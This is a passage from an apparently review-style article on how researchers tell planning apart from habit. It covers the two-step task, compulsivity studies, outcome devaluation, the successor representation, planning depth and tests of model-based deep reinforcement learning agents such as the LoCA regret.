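Practised players may instead have switched from planning to one of the cached strategies that look model-based. In that case, w would stay steady under load even though the players were no longer doing the planning it was supposed to measure.

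### Compulsive symptoms

The best-known use of the task outside the laboratory concerns compulsion, in which people keep repeating an act, such as washing their hands or taking a drug, even though it harms them. This looks like habit without enough planning to restrain it. *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes an early study in which people with binge eating disorder, stimulant addiction or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) were all less model-based than healthy people.

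Then similar deficits turned up in disorders with no obvious compulsive element, including social anxiety and schizophrenia. Gillan and colleagues suspected that the diagnostic categories were the problem. They gave the two-step task and questionnaires about a wide range of symptoms to their two online samples of 548 and 1,413 people from the general population. Weaker planning was most strongly associated with a dimension that combined compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts. The recent review *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* contrasts this dimension with the other two, anxious depression and social withdrawal, and still treats the finding as central evidence about goal-directed control in OCD.

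*Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* tested the idea in 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Patients who reported more compulsivity planned less, whatever their diagnosis, which replicated the earlier link with symptoms. An OCD diagnosis by itself had no association with planning, and its estimated effect was close to zero once the analysis included compulsivity. Earlier studies that found a link with the diagnosis had compared people with OCD to healthy volunteers, so the results may not conflict. If some anxious patients are also compulsive, comparing the two diagnoses will hide a difference that a comparison with healthy people reveals.

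The reason for the link is still unsettled. Compulsive people might understand the task but fail to use that knowledge, or they might never form a good world model. *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations* favours the second explanation, because it found that compulsivity is linked to how the brain represents the task's structure. This fits Feher da Silva and Hare's argument that a low w can come from a poor understanding of the task as easily as from habit.

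### From a correlation to one person

An association in a large group can be real and still predict very little about any one member. With 1,413 people, a correlation of about 0.05 reaches the usual threshold for significance but accounts for only about 0.25% of the variation.

Suppose the correlation between w and compulsive symptoms were much larger, at −0.2. Someone whose w was one standard deviation below average would then be expected to score 0.2 standard deviations above average on symptoms. That person would have about a 58% chance of having more symptoms than average, compared with 50% for someone we knew nothing about. Knowing w would reduce the typical error in predicting a symptom score by only 2%. This is partly because w is measured with a lot of noise. A better measurement might correlate more strongly with symptoms, but forecasts made now have to use the noisy one.

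Gillan and colleagues related people's choices to symptoms those people already had, so they did not forecast anything in the ordinary sense. Weak planning might make compulsion more likely, compulsion might interfere with planning, or something else, such as poor concentration, might affect both. To show that w predicts behaviour, researchers would have to measure it first and then record what people did later.

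### A trait that responds to incentives

Some of the variation in w clearly comes from differences between people. The same person's estimates from different weeks agree fairly well, at least when sessions are close together. Children show almost no model-based control on the original task, and it develops through adolescence. Adults who process information faster, or who do better on tests of resisting distraction, tend to be more model-based.

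The stakes experiment shows most directly that incentives also matter, because each person's w rose and fell with a cue that changed from trial to trial. Higher stakes can raise everyone's w and leave the same people at the top of the ranking, so these findings don't conflict. People may also differ in how strongly they respond. Held and colleagues cite a study in which children adjusted their control to the stakes less than adults did.

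People differ consistently on the original task, even though planning doesn't increase their reward. Kool and colleagues suggest that people may bring beliefs about how useful planning is in everyday life, or that long instructions about the transitions may persuade them that they ought to use this information. Either way, w reflects both a fairly stable disposition and a response to the situation as the person understands it. A low w on a task that doesn't reward planning is therefore poor evidence about what the same person would do when a mistake had serious consequences.

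## What do revaluation and longer planning tasks add?

The weight w summarises hundreds of choices made while rewards change gradually. An experimenter can instead train an agent thoroughly, change one fact about its world, and watch what it does next. Outcome devaluation, the standard test for habits, works this way.

### Train, devalue, test

In the two-lever version that Akam and colleagues describe, a rat learns that the left lever gives pellets of one flavour and the right lever gives pellets of another. The experimenter then makes one flavour less appealing, away from the levers. This can be done by making the rat feel sick after it eats the pellets, or by letting it eat them in its home cage until it wants no more (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). The rat then returns to the levers, which now give no food. If it knows which lever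 led to which flavour, it presses the lever for the less appealing flavour less. A cached policy has no record of flavours, so a rat relying on one favours neither lever. The test uses two levers because a rat that feels ill or full may press any lever less.

The test withholds food because a model-free rat could otherwise learn during it. Suppose the stored value of each lever is 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and a spoiled pellet is worth 0. If the levers still delivered pellets, three presses would lower the spoiled lever's value to 0.125 while the other stayed at 1, and the rat's choices would soon look like planning. Without food, both stored values fall at the same rate, so the rat has no reason to start preferring one lever.

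For the same reason, the test works only once. After enough unrewarded presses, the rat learns that neither lever produces a reward, and the comparison is no longer informative. Two of the human versions below use short tests, one with nine trials and the other lasting three minutes.

A rat that keeps pressing the lever for the spoiled flavour might have a strong habit, but it might also have never learned which lever gave which flavour, or be bad at using that knowledge. De Wit and colleagues stress that this test can't distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control, because it defines each as the absence of the other.

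### Five attempts to create a habit

Rats become insensitive to devaluation after long training, so one would expect the same of people. As of 2018, only one experiment had shown this in people. Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept working for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day.

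De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016, and the last two attempts copied the original experiment closely.

| What people did | People | Training compared | How one outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenter removed one earpiece |
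| Pressed keys for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Instructions announced a market crash |
| Pressed keys for M&M's and Fritos | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Participant ate one snack until full |
| Pressed keys for M&M's and popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Participant ate one snack until full |

In all five experiments, people worked less for the outcome that had lost its value, and longer training did not reliably change this. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74% on the disconnected side and by only 2% on the other. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training adjusted just as well as those with the least. In the last three experiments, the data were about four times as probable if training made no difference as if it did, which is only moderate evidence.

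These results don't show that people lack habits. Participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack to some extent, however long they had trained. De Wit and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too short, and cite a diary study in which a new everyday habit took an average of 66 days to form. People may also find it easy to override a habit in a quiet laboratory. Tricomi and colleagues tested their participants inside a noisy brain scanner, which might have made habits harder to override.

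Other researchers doubt that eating the snacks fully devalues them. Someone who has eaten a bowl of M&M's may still want more, and pressing the key would then be sensible. *The evaluation of devaluation* uses money instead of snacks to avoid this. It again finds no effect of longer training, and argues that the apparent habits in the snack experiments came from incomplete devaluation. Two other groups that failed to replicate the original result proposed the opposite explanation, that most people's habits are already at full strength after brief training.

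More recent attempts have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved the training into a mobile phone game played in daily life, and longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* also reports an effect of overtraining (p = 0.011 in its first experiment). But Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, did not detect habits with the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it. Whether practice appears to create a habit evidently depends a lot on the procedure.

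This affects how we should read w. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people with stronger model-based control on the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation, and a third with a similar result. In all three, the strength of model-free control was unrelated to how well people adjusted. By contrast, an exploratory analysis in the phone-game study found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, while model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed behaviour nor habit. The model-based part of the hybrid model therefore has some independent support, though mixed. The model-free part has hardly any support as a measure of habit, so a low w is better read as little evidence of planning than as evidence of a strong habit.

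### A cache that passes the test

An agent can also adjust to devaluation without planning. The *successor representation* stores, for each state, how often the agent expects to visit every other state from there onward. These predictions are separate from the rewards, so the agent can combine them with new rewards when it chooses.

Let T be the table of transition probabilities under the agent's current policy, with a row for each state and a column for each possible next state. Let r be the list of rewards in the states, and let γ be the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The values of the states are the rewards now, plus the discounted rewards one step ahead, plus those two steps ahead, and so on:

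V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + …

*Reward Bases* shows that regrouping the terms is enough to separate the predictions from the rewards:

V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

I is the identity matrix, which stands for the state the agent is in now. Multiplying the sum in brackets by (I − γT) cancels everything except I, so

M = (I − γT)⁻¹

In a corridor with three rooms, X leads to Y, Y leads to Z, and the run ends at Z. With γ at 0.9, M is as follows.

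| Starting in | Visits to X | Visits to Y | Visits to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Z holds 10 units of food and the other rooms are empty, X is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the agent can either enter at X or take 5 units and stay out, it enters.

Now the food in Z drops to 2 units, and the agent learns this when it is placed directly in Z. It corrects one entry in r. At its next choice, X is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the agent stays out. It makes this choice without having walked the corridor since the change or worked through the rooms one by one.

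Suppose instead that Z still holds 10 units but somebody locks the door between Y and Z. We then start the agent in Y, where it finds that the run now ends. It corrects the row for Y, and the value of Y falls to zero. But the row for X still predicts 0.81 visits to Z, so the agent values X at 8.1 and enters it, even though X leads only to Y, which the agent now values at zero.

An agent can use prediction errors to learn M from experience, much as the model-free rat learned its values. After walking from X to Y, it moves the row for X part of the way towards the sum of one visit to X and 0.9 times the row for Y. With a learning rate of 0.5, one run cuts the predicted visits to Z from X from 0.81 to 0.405. X is then worth 4.05, and the agent stays out.

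| Agent | What it stores | Value of X after the food drops to 2 | Value of X after the door closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner | total value of each state | 8.1, so it enters | 8.1, so it enters |
| Successor representation | predicted visits, and rewards | 1.62, so it stays out | 8.1, so it enters |
| Full planner | next-step transitions, and rewards | 1.62, so it stays out | 0, so it stays out |

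The first change is a *reward revaluation* and the second a *transition revaluation*. Outcome devaluation is a reward revaluation, so it can't distinguish the last two agents. The two-step task can't either, because its transitions never change. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) make this point about both kinds of test in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. An agent that never looks ahead step by step can therefore still have a high w.

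M also depends on the agent's policy. In the maze with four boxes, suppose a rat has learned to turn right at the right fork, towards 3 units of food and away from 2. For a right turn at the start, M contains one visit to the box with 3 and none to the box with 2. If the box with 2 now holds 10, a planner goes right at the start. A rat using the successor representation multiplies the 10 by zero visits, so it still values the right turn at 3 and goes left for 4. Researchers call this change in reward a *policy revaluation* because it changes the best action at a later state.

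Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, tested simulated agents in versions of Tolman's mazes. An agent with a successor representation immediately found the shortest path to a newly placed reward. But when a barrier blocked its usual route, it still headed for the barrier, whatever its parameter settings. The agent's advantage is speed, because it computes a value with one round of multiplication and addition, however long the path. It does need a large table (a million entries for a thousand states).

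Animals can sometimes solve detour problems, so Russek and colleagues also looked at ways to repair the method. One also stores T and recomputes M from it before each choice. Another replays past experience between choices, which updates earlier states to reflect the barrier. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* tested whether such replay helps people adjust, using a reward revaluation task with 24 participants. With enough replay, even a model-free cache reaches the values a planner would compute. An agent that adjusts after a rest may therefore have updated its cache during the rest, whereas one that adjusts immediately has had less chance to.

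### Are people worse with changed transitions?

Momennejad and colleagues compared the two changes directly in two experiments published in 2017. In the first, 58 people each played 20 short games. In each game, they saw six pictures in two fixed sequences of three, with a different reward at the end of each sequence, and rated which starting picture led to more reward. Next they saw only the middle and final pictures. In eight games the two final rewards were swapped, in another eight each middle picture now led to the other sequence's final picture, and in four nothing had changed. Then they rated the starting pictures again.

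Both swaps reverse the right answer. A planner should adjust equally to both, a model-free learner should adjust to neither, and a mixture of the two should adjust partly, but by the same amount for each swap. People adjusted more when the rewards were swapped than when the transitions were swapped (p < 0.01). They still adjusted to changed transitions far more than in the games without a change (p < 0.001), so a successor representation alone can't explain the results. A mixture of a successor representation and planning fitted the results well. People also took longer to answer after the transitions changed, as they might if they had to fall back on planning.

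The second experiment added a policy revaluation to test whether people just learn new transitions less well than new rewards. A policy revaluation changes only a reward, but a successor representation still fails to adapt to it. The researchers analysed data from 88 people who moved through the rooms of a castle and made one test choice after each kind of change. The odds of switching to the newly best option were about 2.2 times as high after a reward revaluation as after a transition revaluation, and about 1.9 times as high as after a policy revaluation. Since people did nearly as badly after a policy revaluation as after a transition revaluation, poor learning of transitions seemed unlikely to explain the results.

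Later evidence has weakened that argument. Musial and colleagues extended the task to ten states and gave it to 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. Participants again handled reward revaluation much better than transition revaluation, but they handled policy revaluation as well as reward revaluation. Neither a standard successor representation nor a mixture of one with planning predicts that equal performance. A planner that learns transitions more slowly than rewards would produce this result.

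Musial and colleagues prefer another explanation. Each game began with four forced trials that covered every path once, so people may have built their predictions as if all paths were equally likely and then kept them. These predictions include visits to states that the person later avoids, so they still work after policy revaluation but fail when transitions change. Combined with some model-free learning, a version of this account fitted the choices better than the slow-learning planner (average BIC 125.8 against 130.9). People also responded faster after changed transitions than after changed rewards, the reverse of the 2017 result, which is odd if they were doing extra planning.

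The researchers came up with this account after seeing the data, and they don't claim to have ruled out the planner. To test between the two, they propose giving people more experience of the changed transitions in the later part of the task. A slow-learning planner would gradually learn the changes, whereas the stored predictions for the starting state would stay wrong.

The setting can also change which kind of control people use, even when the structure of the task stays the same. Half the participants collected drinks in a virtual bar, and the other half searched a virtual apartment for cash. In the bar, the advantage of reward over transition revaluation was smaller, and the fitted models gave more weight to model-free values. This effect of setting did not differ between high-risk and low-risk drinkers.

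### How far ahead people look

Revaluation tests show whether an agent responds to a change, but they usually involve only two or three steps. The two-step task is also short. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out that the task's decision tree is small enough to search completely, whereas in real life people have to decide which possibilities to ignore.

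Huys and colleagues studied how people plan over longer sequences of choices. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) summarises the work as showing that people plan along several branches of the decision tree but drop, or *prune*, the unpromising ones. Pruning saves effort but can miss good options. Suppose one path loses 5 points and then gains 12, while another gains 2 points twice. A planner that drops any branch starting with a large loss takes the second path and earns 4 points instead of 7. This planner uses an accurate world model but still makes a mistake that more search would have prevented.

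Van Opheusden and colleagues measured how far ahead people search in a game much harder than the two-step task. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can search them all.

The fitted model plays the game roughly as a chess program would. It scores a position by a weighted count of features, such as three pieces in a row with a free square, but overlooks some features at random, as an inattentive person might. To choose a move, it scores the position after each legal move and discards the moves that score well below the best. It then takes the most promising line so far, considers the opponent's replies, revises the scores, and repeats. After each round it has a fixed probability of stopping, and when it stops it plays the move with the highest score.

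The researchers adjust ten parameters, including the feature weights, the pruning threshold and the probability of stopping, to make the person's actual moves as probable as possible. They then calculate planning depth, which isn't one of the ten, from the trees that the fitted model builds. Depth is the length of the line of play that the model rates best for both sides. A low probability of stopping generally gives larger trees and greater depth. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the average player in these data corresponds to 636 rounds of search, or a depth of about five moves.

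In the main experiment, 30 people played over five sessions, and their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version, so practice doesn't always replace planning with habit. The players moved faster in later sessions, so they weren't searching further just by taking more time. Experienced players were better at remembering the features that matter in the game, which may let them evaluate more positions per second.

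A separate experiment tested whether the measure responds to thinking time by giving thirty people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their fitted depth was greater when they had longer, but they played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more features. The fitted model also predicted how long people took over a move (average correlation 0.35) and which squares they looked at (0.54), although the researchers had fitted it only to moves. This is reasonable evidence that people search in roughly the way the model does.

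Differences in estimated planning depth are more reliable than the absolute values. The estimates of four to six moves are higher than players' own reports and the results of earlier studies. The fitted model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, which people have no reason to do. When van Opheusden and colleagues let the model stop early, the estimated depth fell, and they could not tell from people's moves alone which stopping rule was right. Estimated depth still increased with practice under a range of stopping rules.

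### Why depth is not another w

The hybrid model assumes that the planner searches the whole tree, and w measures how strongly the planner's values influence the choice. Depth is how far a planner searches before it relies on a quick judgement of the position. A person who always looks two steps ahead could have a w of 1 on the two-step task and still search shallowly in four-in-a-row. Someone else might search six moves ahead in a game they care about and have a low w on a task where planning doesn't increase reward.

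Planning depth, like w, varies with what a problem demands. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* gave people problems that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. At every level, the planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required best matched people's initial moves. A shallow estimate on an easy problem is therefore weak evidence of how far the person could look ahead.

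The two measures also share a weakness. The fitting procedure assigns a depth to any series of moves, including those of a player that does no search. If a cached policy has learned to recognise patterns that the fitted model's simple features leave out, its good moves could be mistaken for deep planning. Van Opheusden and colleagues found no sign of this confusion among the features they included, but say they can't rule it out for others. Response times and eye movements help distinguish planning from pattern recognition in people, but may not be available for a neural network trained on millions of games.

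Revaluation can measure planning depth without assuming a particular search method. An experimenter could change a reward one step from the start, then two steps, and so on, letting the agent discover each change only where it occurs. The measure is the distance at which the agent's first choice stops adjusting. A planner that searches three steps and then relies on a cached value should respond to the first three changes and miss the fourth. An agent using a successor representation would respond to changed rewards at any distance along its usual route, so the experimenter would have to repeat the series with changed transitions. Such local changes are easy to set up in simulated mazes for deep reinforcement learning agents, and written instructions can do much the same for language agents.

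## What do these tests show about deep reinforcement learning agents?

Researchers have tested neural networks with both the two-step task and local changes in reward. The two-step experiments came first, and in them, puzzlingly, networks trained by a purely model-free method made choices that resembled a planner's.

### A planner's choices from model-free training

The networks in these experiments learn at two speeds. During training, an algorithm slowly adjusts the weights while the network performs thousands of short tasks of the same kind. The network is *recurrent*: its internal activity carries over from one step to the next, so it can respond to earlier events in the current task. After enough training, the network can learn a new task through changes in this activity alone, while its weights stay fixed. This procedure is called *meta-reinforcement learning*.

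*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used a simplified two-step task. Each first-stage option led to its usual second-stage state 75% of the time and to the other state 25% of the time, and these probabilities never changed. One second-stage state gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. The computer chose at random which state was better for each episode of ten trials.

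At every step, the network received the current state, its own last action, the last reward and the step number. It learned by advantage actor-critic, a model-free algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the network predicted. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and calculated the four stay probabilities. These probabilities matched a planner's and showed no sign of direct reinforcement. Networks that did not receive the reward as an input performed at chance.

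*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) followed with a larger experiment. Common transitions now occurred on 80% of trials, episodes lasted 100 trials, and each trial had a 2.5% chance of switching which state was better. All eight networks, trained from different random starting points, showed the planner's pattern.

The researchers also compared one network's prediction errors with those of a planner and a model-free learner. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, and the part unique to the model-free learner's errors accounted for almost none. In the brain scans of Daw and colleagues, by contrast, the signal in the striatum reflected both kinds of error.

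### The same choices without looking ahead

A network could produce all of this in the same way as the latent-state agent of Akam and colleagues, by inferring which state currently pays and giving a fixed response to each answer. The inference doesn't even require the transition probabilities. Suppose the network picks A, reaches state b by a rare transition and wins. By Bayes' rule,

new odds that b is good = old odds × (chance of this trial if b is good ÷ chance of this trial if a is good)

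The chance of this trial is the chance of reaching b from A multiplied by the chance of a win in b. The chance of reaching b is 0.2 whichever state is good, so it cancels in the ratio between the two cases, leaving 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Where A and B lead matters only for the two responses, which ordinary reward learning can set during training.

The network has many chances to find this solution during training. In the 2018 experiment, each network trained for 10,000 episodes, or a million trials, all with the same transition probabilities.

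The prediction errors don't rule out a model-free system either. The planner that Wang and colleagues used for comparison also inferred which state was good, so a network that made the same inference would have values and prediction errors similar to the planner's, however it chose its actions. In their 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suspect that their network may be a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task. They add that more varied training might produce more explicit planning, and cite earlier recurrent networks that learned to solve random mazes by approximating a standard planning method.

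### What the internal activity represents

Another simulation in the 2018 work suggests that these networks do infer latent states. Only one of two cues led to reward, and the cues sometimes swapped roles between episodes. Once the network had encountered one cue's new outcome, its prediction error for the other cue changed immediately. Its activity at the start of a trial fell into two clusters, one for each condition, and switched from one cluster to the other after a swap. A latent-state agent needs this information, but a planner could use it too.

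In *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) tested whether the only useful thing an ordinary network remembers is a belief about which task it is in. They built a second agent and erased its memory between attempts at a task, but told it which task it faced after the first attempt. If the hypothesis was right, the two agents should behave alike, and they did. In a game where one of two levers always gave a reward, both averaged 9.5 wins in ten pulls. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched on the first attempt and went straight to the goal on the second.

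The comparison is weaker than it looks, because any agent that masters the game will average 9.5, the best possible average when the first pull is a guess. The experiment therefore shows that a belief about the current task is enough to produce this behaviour, but the network might compute more than that.

Alver and Precup also offer an explanation, which they did not test, for the planner-like choices in the two-step task. They argue that a network has to model the task's transitions and rewards to update its belief accurately. This is generally true, but in this version of the task the transitions are the same in both conditions and cancel out of the update. An accurate belief is therefore no evidence that the network has learned where A and B lead.

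### Adding a memory for particular episodes

*Been There, Done That* (2018) gave a similar network an episodic memory, which stores past internal states and retrieves them when a matching cue appears. On half the trials, the first stage showed a cue from an earlier trial. If the network then reached the same second-stage state as on that trial, it always got the same reward. It could therefore learn from either the trial just before or the remembered one, and in both cases it could take the transition between stages into account or ignore it.

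The researchers fitted a weight to each of these four strategies. Without a cue, the network's choices reflected both model-free and model-based learning from the previous trial. With a cue, they also reflected model-based, but not model-free, use of the remembered trial. People had shown the same combination in an earlier experiment. In *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues interpret such a network as a general model-free learner that acquires and coordinates the other learning methods.

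This mixture differs from the purely model-based pattern in the earlier networks, but these fitted weights also don't show how the network chose. A network that retrieves "b was rewarded on that trial" can respond with a stored "choose B" without working out where B leads. The fitted model's four candidate strategies did not include this one.

The researchers also measured the gate that lets remembered states back into the network's activity. It was more open on cued trials where the network chose correctly (0.365 versus 0.358). The difference was highly statistically significant, but they described it as very small.

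### A cost for complicated behaviour

None of these networks had any reason to keep planning and habit apart. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built an agent that did. It consists of two recurrent networks that receive the same inputs. One produces a default policy, and the other produces a control policy that can override it and determines what the agent does. Training maximises

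reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + cost of departing from it)

The number λ sets how much simplicity matters relative to reward. Noise in the default network's connections penalises complexity, so that network retains only the regularities worth their cost. The cost of departing is the number of extra bits needed to describe the control policy's choices to someone who expects the default policy. For each action, this is

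control probability × log₂(control probability ÷ default probability)

and the total is the sum over actions. Suppose the default policy is direct reinforcement and the control policy is the planner from the earlier worked example. After a rewarded rare transition, they stay with A 78% and 38% of the time, so the departure costs 0.53 bits. After a rewarded common transition the planner stays 62% of the time, and the cost is only 0.09 bits. Planning is worth its cost only where it earns enough extra reward.

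Moskovitz and colleagues trained this agent on a two-step task in which the transitions occasionally reversed and a cue signaled each reversal. With carefully chosen settings, the control policy showed the planner's pattern and the default policy showed the model-free one. Removing the control network made the agent's choices less model-based, much as disrupting the prefrontal cortex does in people.

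The networks divided this way only in some settings. Across a broader range, mixed patterns were common, and either network could look mainly model-based, mainly model-free or repetitive. The experiment therefore shows that a preference for simple behaviour can separate the two kinds of control, but it gives little reason to expect the same separation in an agent trained for another purpose.

The agent also developed something like a habit. After it learned to press a lever for reward, the reward began to arrive whether it pressed or not. The longer the agent had trained, the more slowly it stopped pressing, because its default policy had come to include pressing and departing from that policy now carried a penalty. Removing the default network reduced the effect. Experimenters have found this effect of long training much harder to produce in people.

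### Changing one end of the world

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test that works on almost any reinforcement learning agent, whatever its internal design. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The agent moves around an environment with an end point on each side, T1 and T2, and reaching either one ends the run.

| Phase | Where the agent starts | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 |
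|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anywhere | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | only close to T1 | 1 | 2, but out of reach |
| 3 | anywhere | 1 | 2 |

In phase 1, the agent trains until it has fully learned to head for T1. In phase 2, it learns that the reward at T1 has dropped to 1. A one-way passage surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside can't leave and experience the consequences elsewhere. This serves the same purpose as putting the rat directly into the box with less food. In phase 3, the agent starts roughly midway between the end points, to test whether it now heads for T2.

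The small change has to reverse the best action almost everywhere, and whether it does depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward loses half its value over about 23 steps. In phase 1, T1 is therefore the better destination unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, T2 is better unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T1. The simplest test environment was a grid 25 squares long and 4 wide, so the better destination switches from T1 to T2 for nearly every square.

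During phase 3, the experimenters regularly pause training and record the fraction of test runs that reach T2 within a time limit. The *LoCA regret* adds up the shortfalls:

LoCA regret = sum of (1 − fraction reaching T2) × training steps between tests

If tests occur every 1,000 steps and the fractions are 0, 0.5 and 0.9, then 1 in every later test, the regret is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) × 1,000 = 1,600 steps. An ideal planner scores zero because it heads for T2 from the first test.

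| Environment and agent | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: full planner | 7.3 | 0 |
| Grid: full planner that learns its world model slowly | 78.8 | 0 |
| Grid: planner that updates only the current state's value | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Grid: Sarsa, a model-free learner | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Mountain Car: Sarsa | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Mountain Car: MuZero, best version | 15.2 | 2.2 |

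The figures are in thousands of steps. The slow planner needs far more experience than Sarsa to learn the task from scratch, but it adapts perfectly to the local change. Van Seijen and colleagues wanted a new measure because learning speed on a single task, the usual measure of progress in model-based reinforcement learning, would have wrongly ranked Sarsa above the planner.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The test version added a second end point at the bottom of the valley. MuZero adapted better than Sarsa, but its score was still far from zero, and doubling its search from 50 simulated futures to 100 made no substantial difference. PlaNet, an agent that searches for a good sequence of actions in a learned world model, couldn't solve the original task, so its failure provided no evidence about how it adapts.

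### Why agents with world models failed

Two years later, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They start test runs from anywhere, measure the average reward, and count an agent as adaptive if it comes close to the best possible performance by the end of phase 2. They don't classify agents that never mastered phase 1. The simplified test avoids the arbitrary time limit and works in environments where even a perfect agent sometimes ends up in the wrong place by chance.

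PlaNet and DreamerV2 both failed the test in Reacher, an environment where a jointed arm has to touch a target and the agent receives only images as input. DreamerV2, like Dyna, learns from experience generated by its world model and then acts without searching.

Wan and colleagues identified several ways an agent with a world model can fail. One is that some agents update stored values only for the states they are currently visiting. In phase 2 these states are all close to T1, so the values elsewhere stay out of date. The researchers think this is part of why MuZero failed.

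Other world models predict several steps ahead in one go. Those predictions depend on how the agent usually acts in between, so they incorporate the old policy, as a successor representation does. Predicting further ahead can evidently speed up ordinary learning but destroy the ability to adapt. In the grid experiments of van Seijen and colleagues, lengthening the prediction from one step to five reduced regret from 43,000 to 34,500 steps on a task learned from scratch, but raised LoCA regret from 1,700 to 34,800.

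PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed because of their training data. Both keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that they sample to train their networks. If the buffer is large, phase 2 begins with many samples in which T1 still gives a reward of 4. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamerV2 then predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1. That is more than the 2 available at T2, so an agent that planned perfectly with this world model would keep going to T1.

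A small buffer soon loses the old samples, but it also loses the samples from outside the area around T1. The network then predicts the correct reward of about 1 at T1 but forgets the reward at T2. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train only on something new. Wan and colleagues saw the same effect when they cleared the buffer at the start of phase 2, so even telling the agent that something had changed did not help.

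Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved the problem by changing which samples the agent discards. When a new sample arrives and its neighbourhood in the buffer is full, the agent deletes the oldest sample from that neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods are defined by a separate network, trained at the start on random movements, that places states one action apart close together. The buffer therefore loses old rewards at T1 quickly but keeps samples from T2.

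With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed on Reacher, and a neural-network version of Dyna passed on Mountain Car and a small grid. The Mountain Car agent needed only about 30,000 stored samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. The agents had therefore failed originally because their world models were wrong about one important fact, and the failure wasn't evidence that they lacked a world model or couldn't plan.

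### What a pass means

Wan and colleagues argue that the size of the LoCA regret doesn't measure how far an agent is from ideal planning. Once phase 3 begins, the agent gains experience of the whole environment, so any competent learner will improve. How fast it improves depends on many things besides planning, such as exploration and how it represents states. In their view, zero regret is informative, but any regret above zero shows only that the agent failed to adapt, so a regret of 2,200 is not evidence of more planning than a regret of 7,300.

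Researchers who use LoCA still treat a pass as a sign of model-based learning, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues go further, saying that an agent cannot pass without an internal world model. This seems close to right for an agent that has only ever known T1 to give more reward. A successor representation would normally fail, because the predictions it learned on the way to T1 contain hardly any visits to T2. In this respect LoCA is a stricter test than outcome devaluation. But an agent that had previously trained with both arrangements of rewards could store a route to each end point and switch routes when it saw the new reward. The claim therefore depends on the agent's training history as well as on its behaviour in the test.

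LoCA tests whether an agent adjusts its behaviour elsewhere after a local change, not whether it plans at decision time. An agent can make that adjustment before the decision or during it. The modified DreamerV2 passes while acting from a cached policy, which it retrained on imagined trajectories during phase 2. The unmodified PlaNet fails, even though it searches before it acts.

### More recent agents

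*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the agent separate world models for different parts of the environment, so that retraining one part leaves the others intact. Standard versions of PlaNet and Dreamer again failed on Reacher. The versions with partial models passed and adapted much faster than those with the modified replay buffer.

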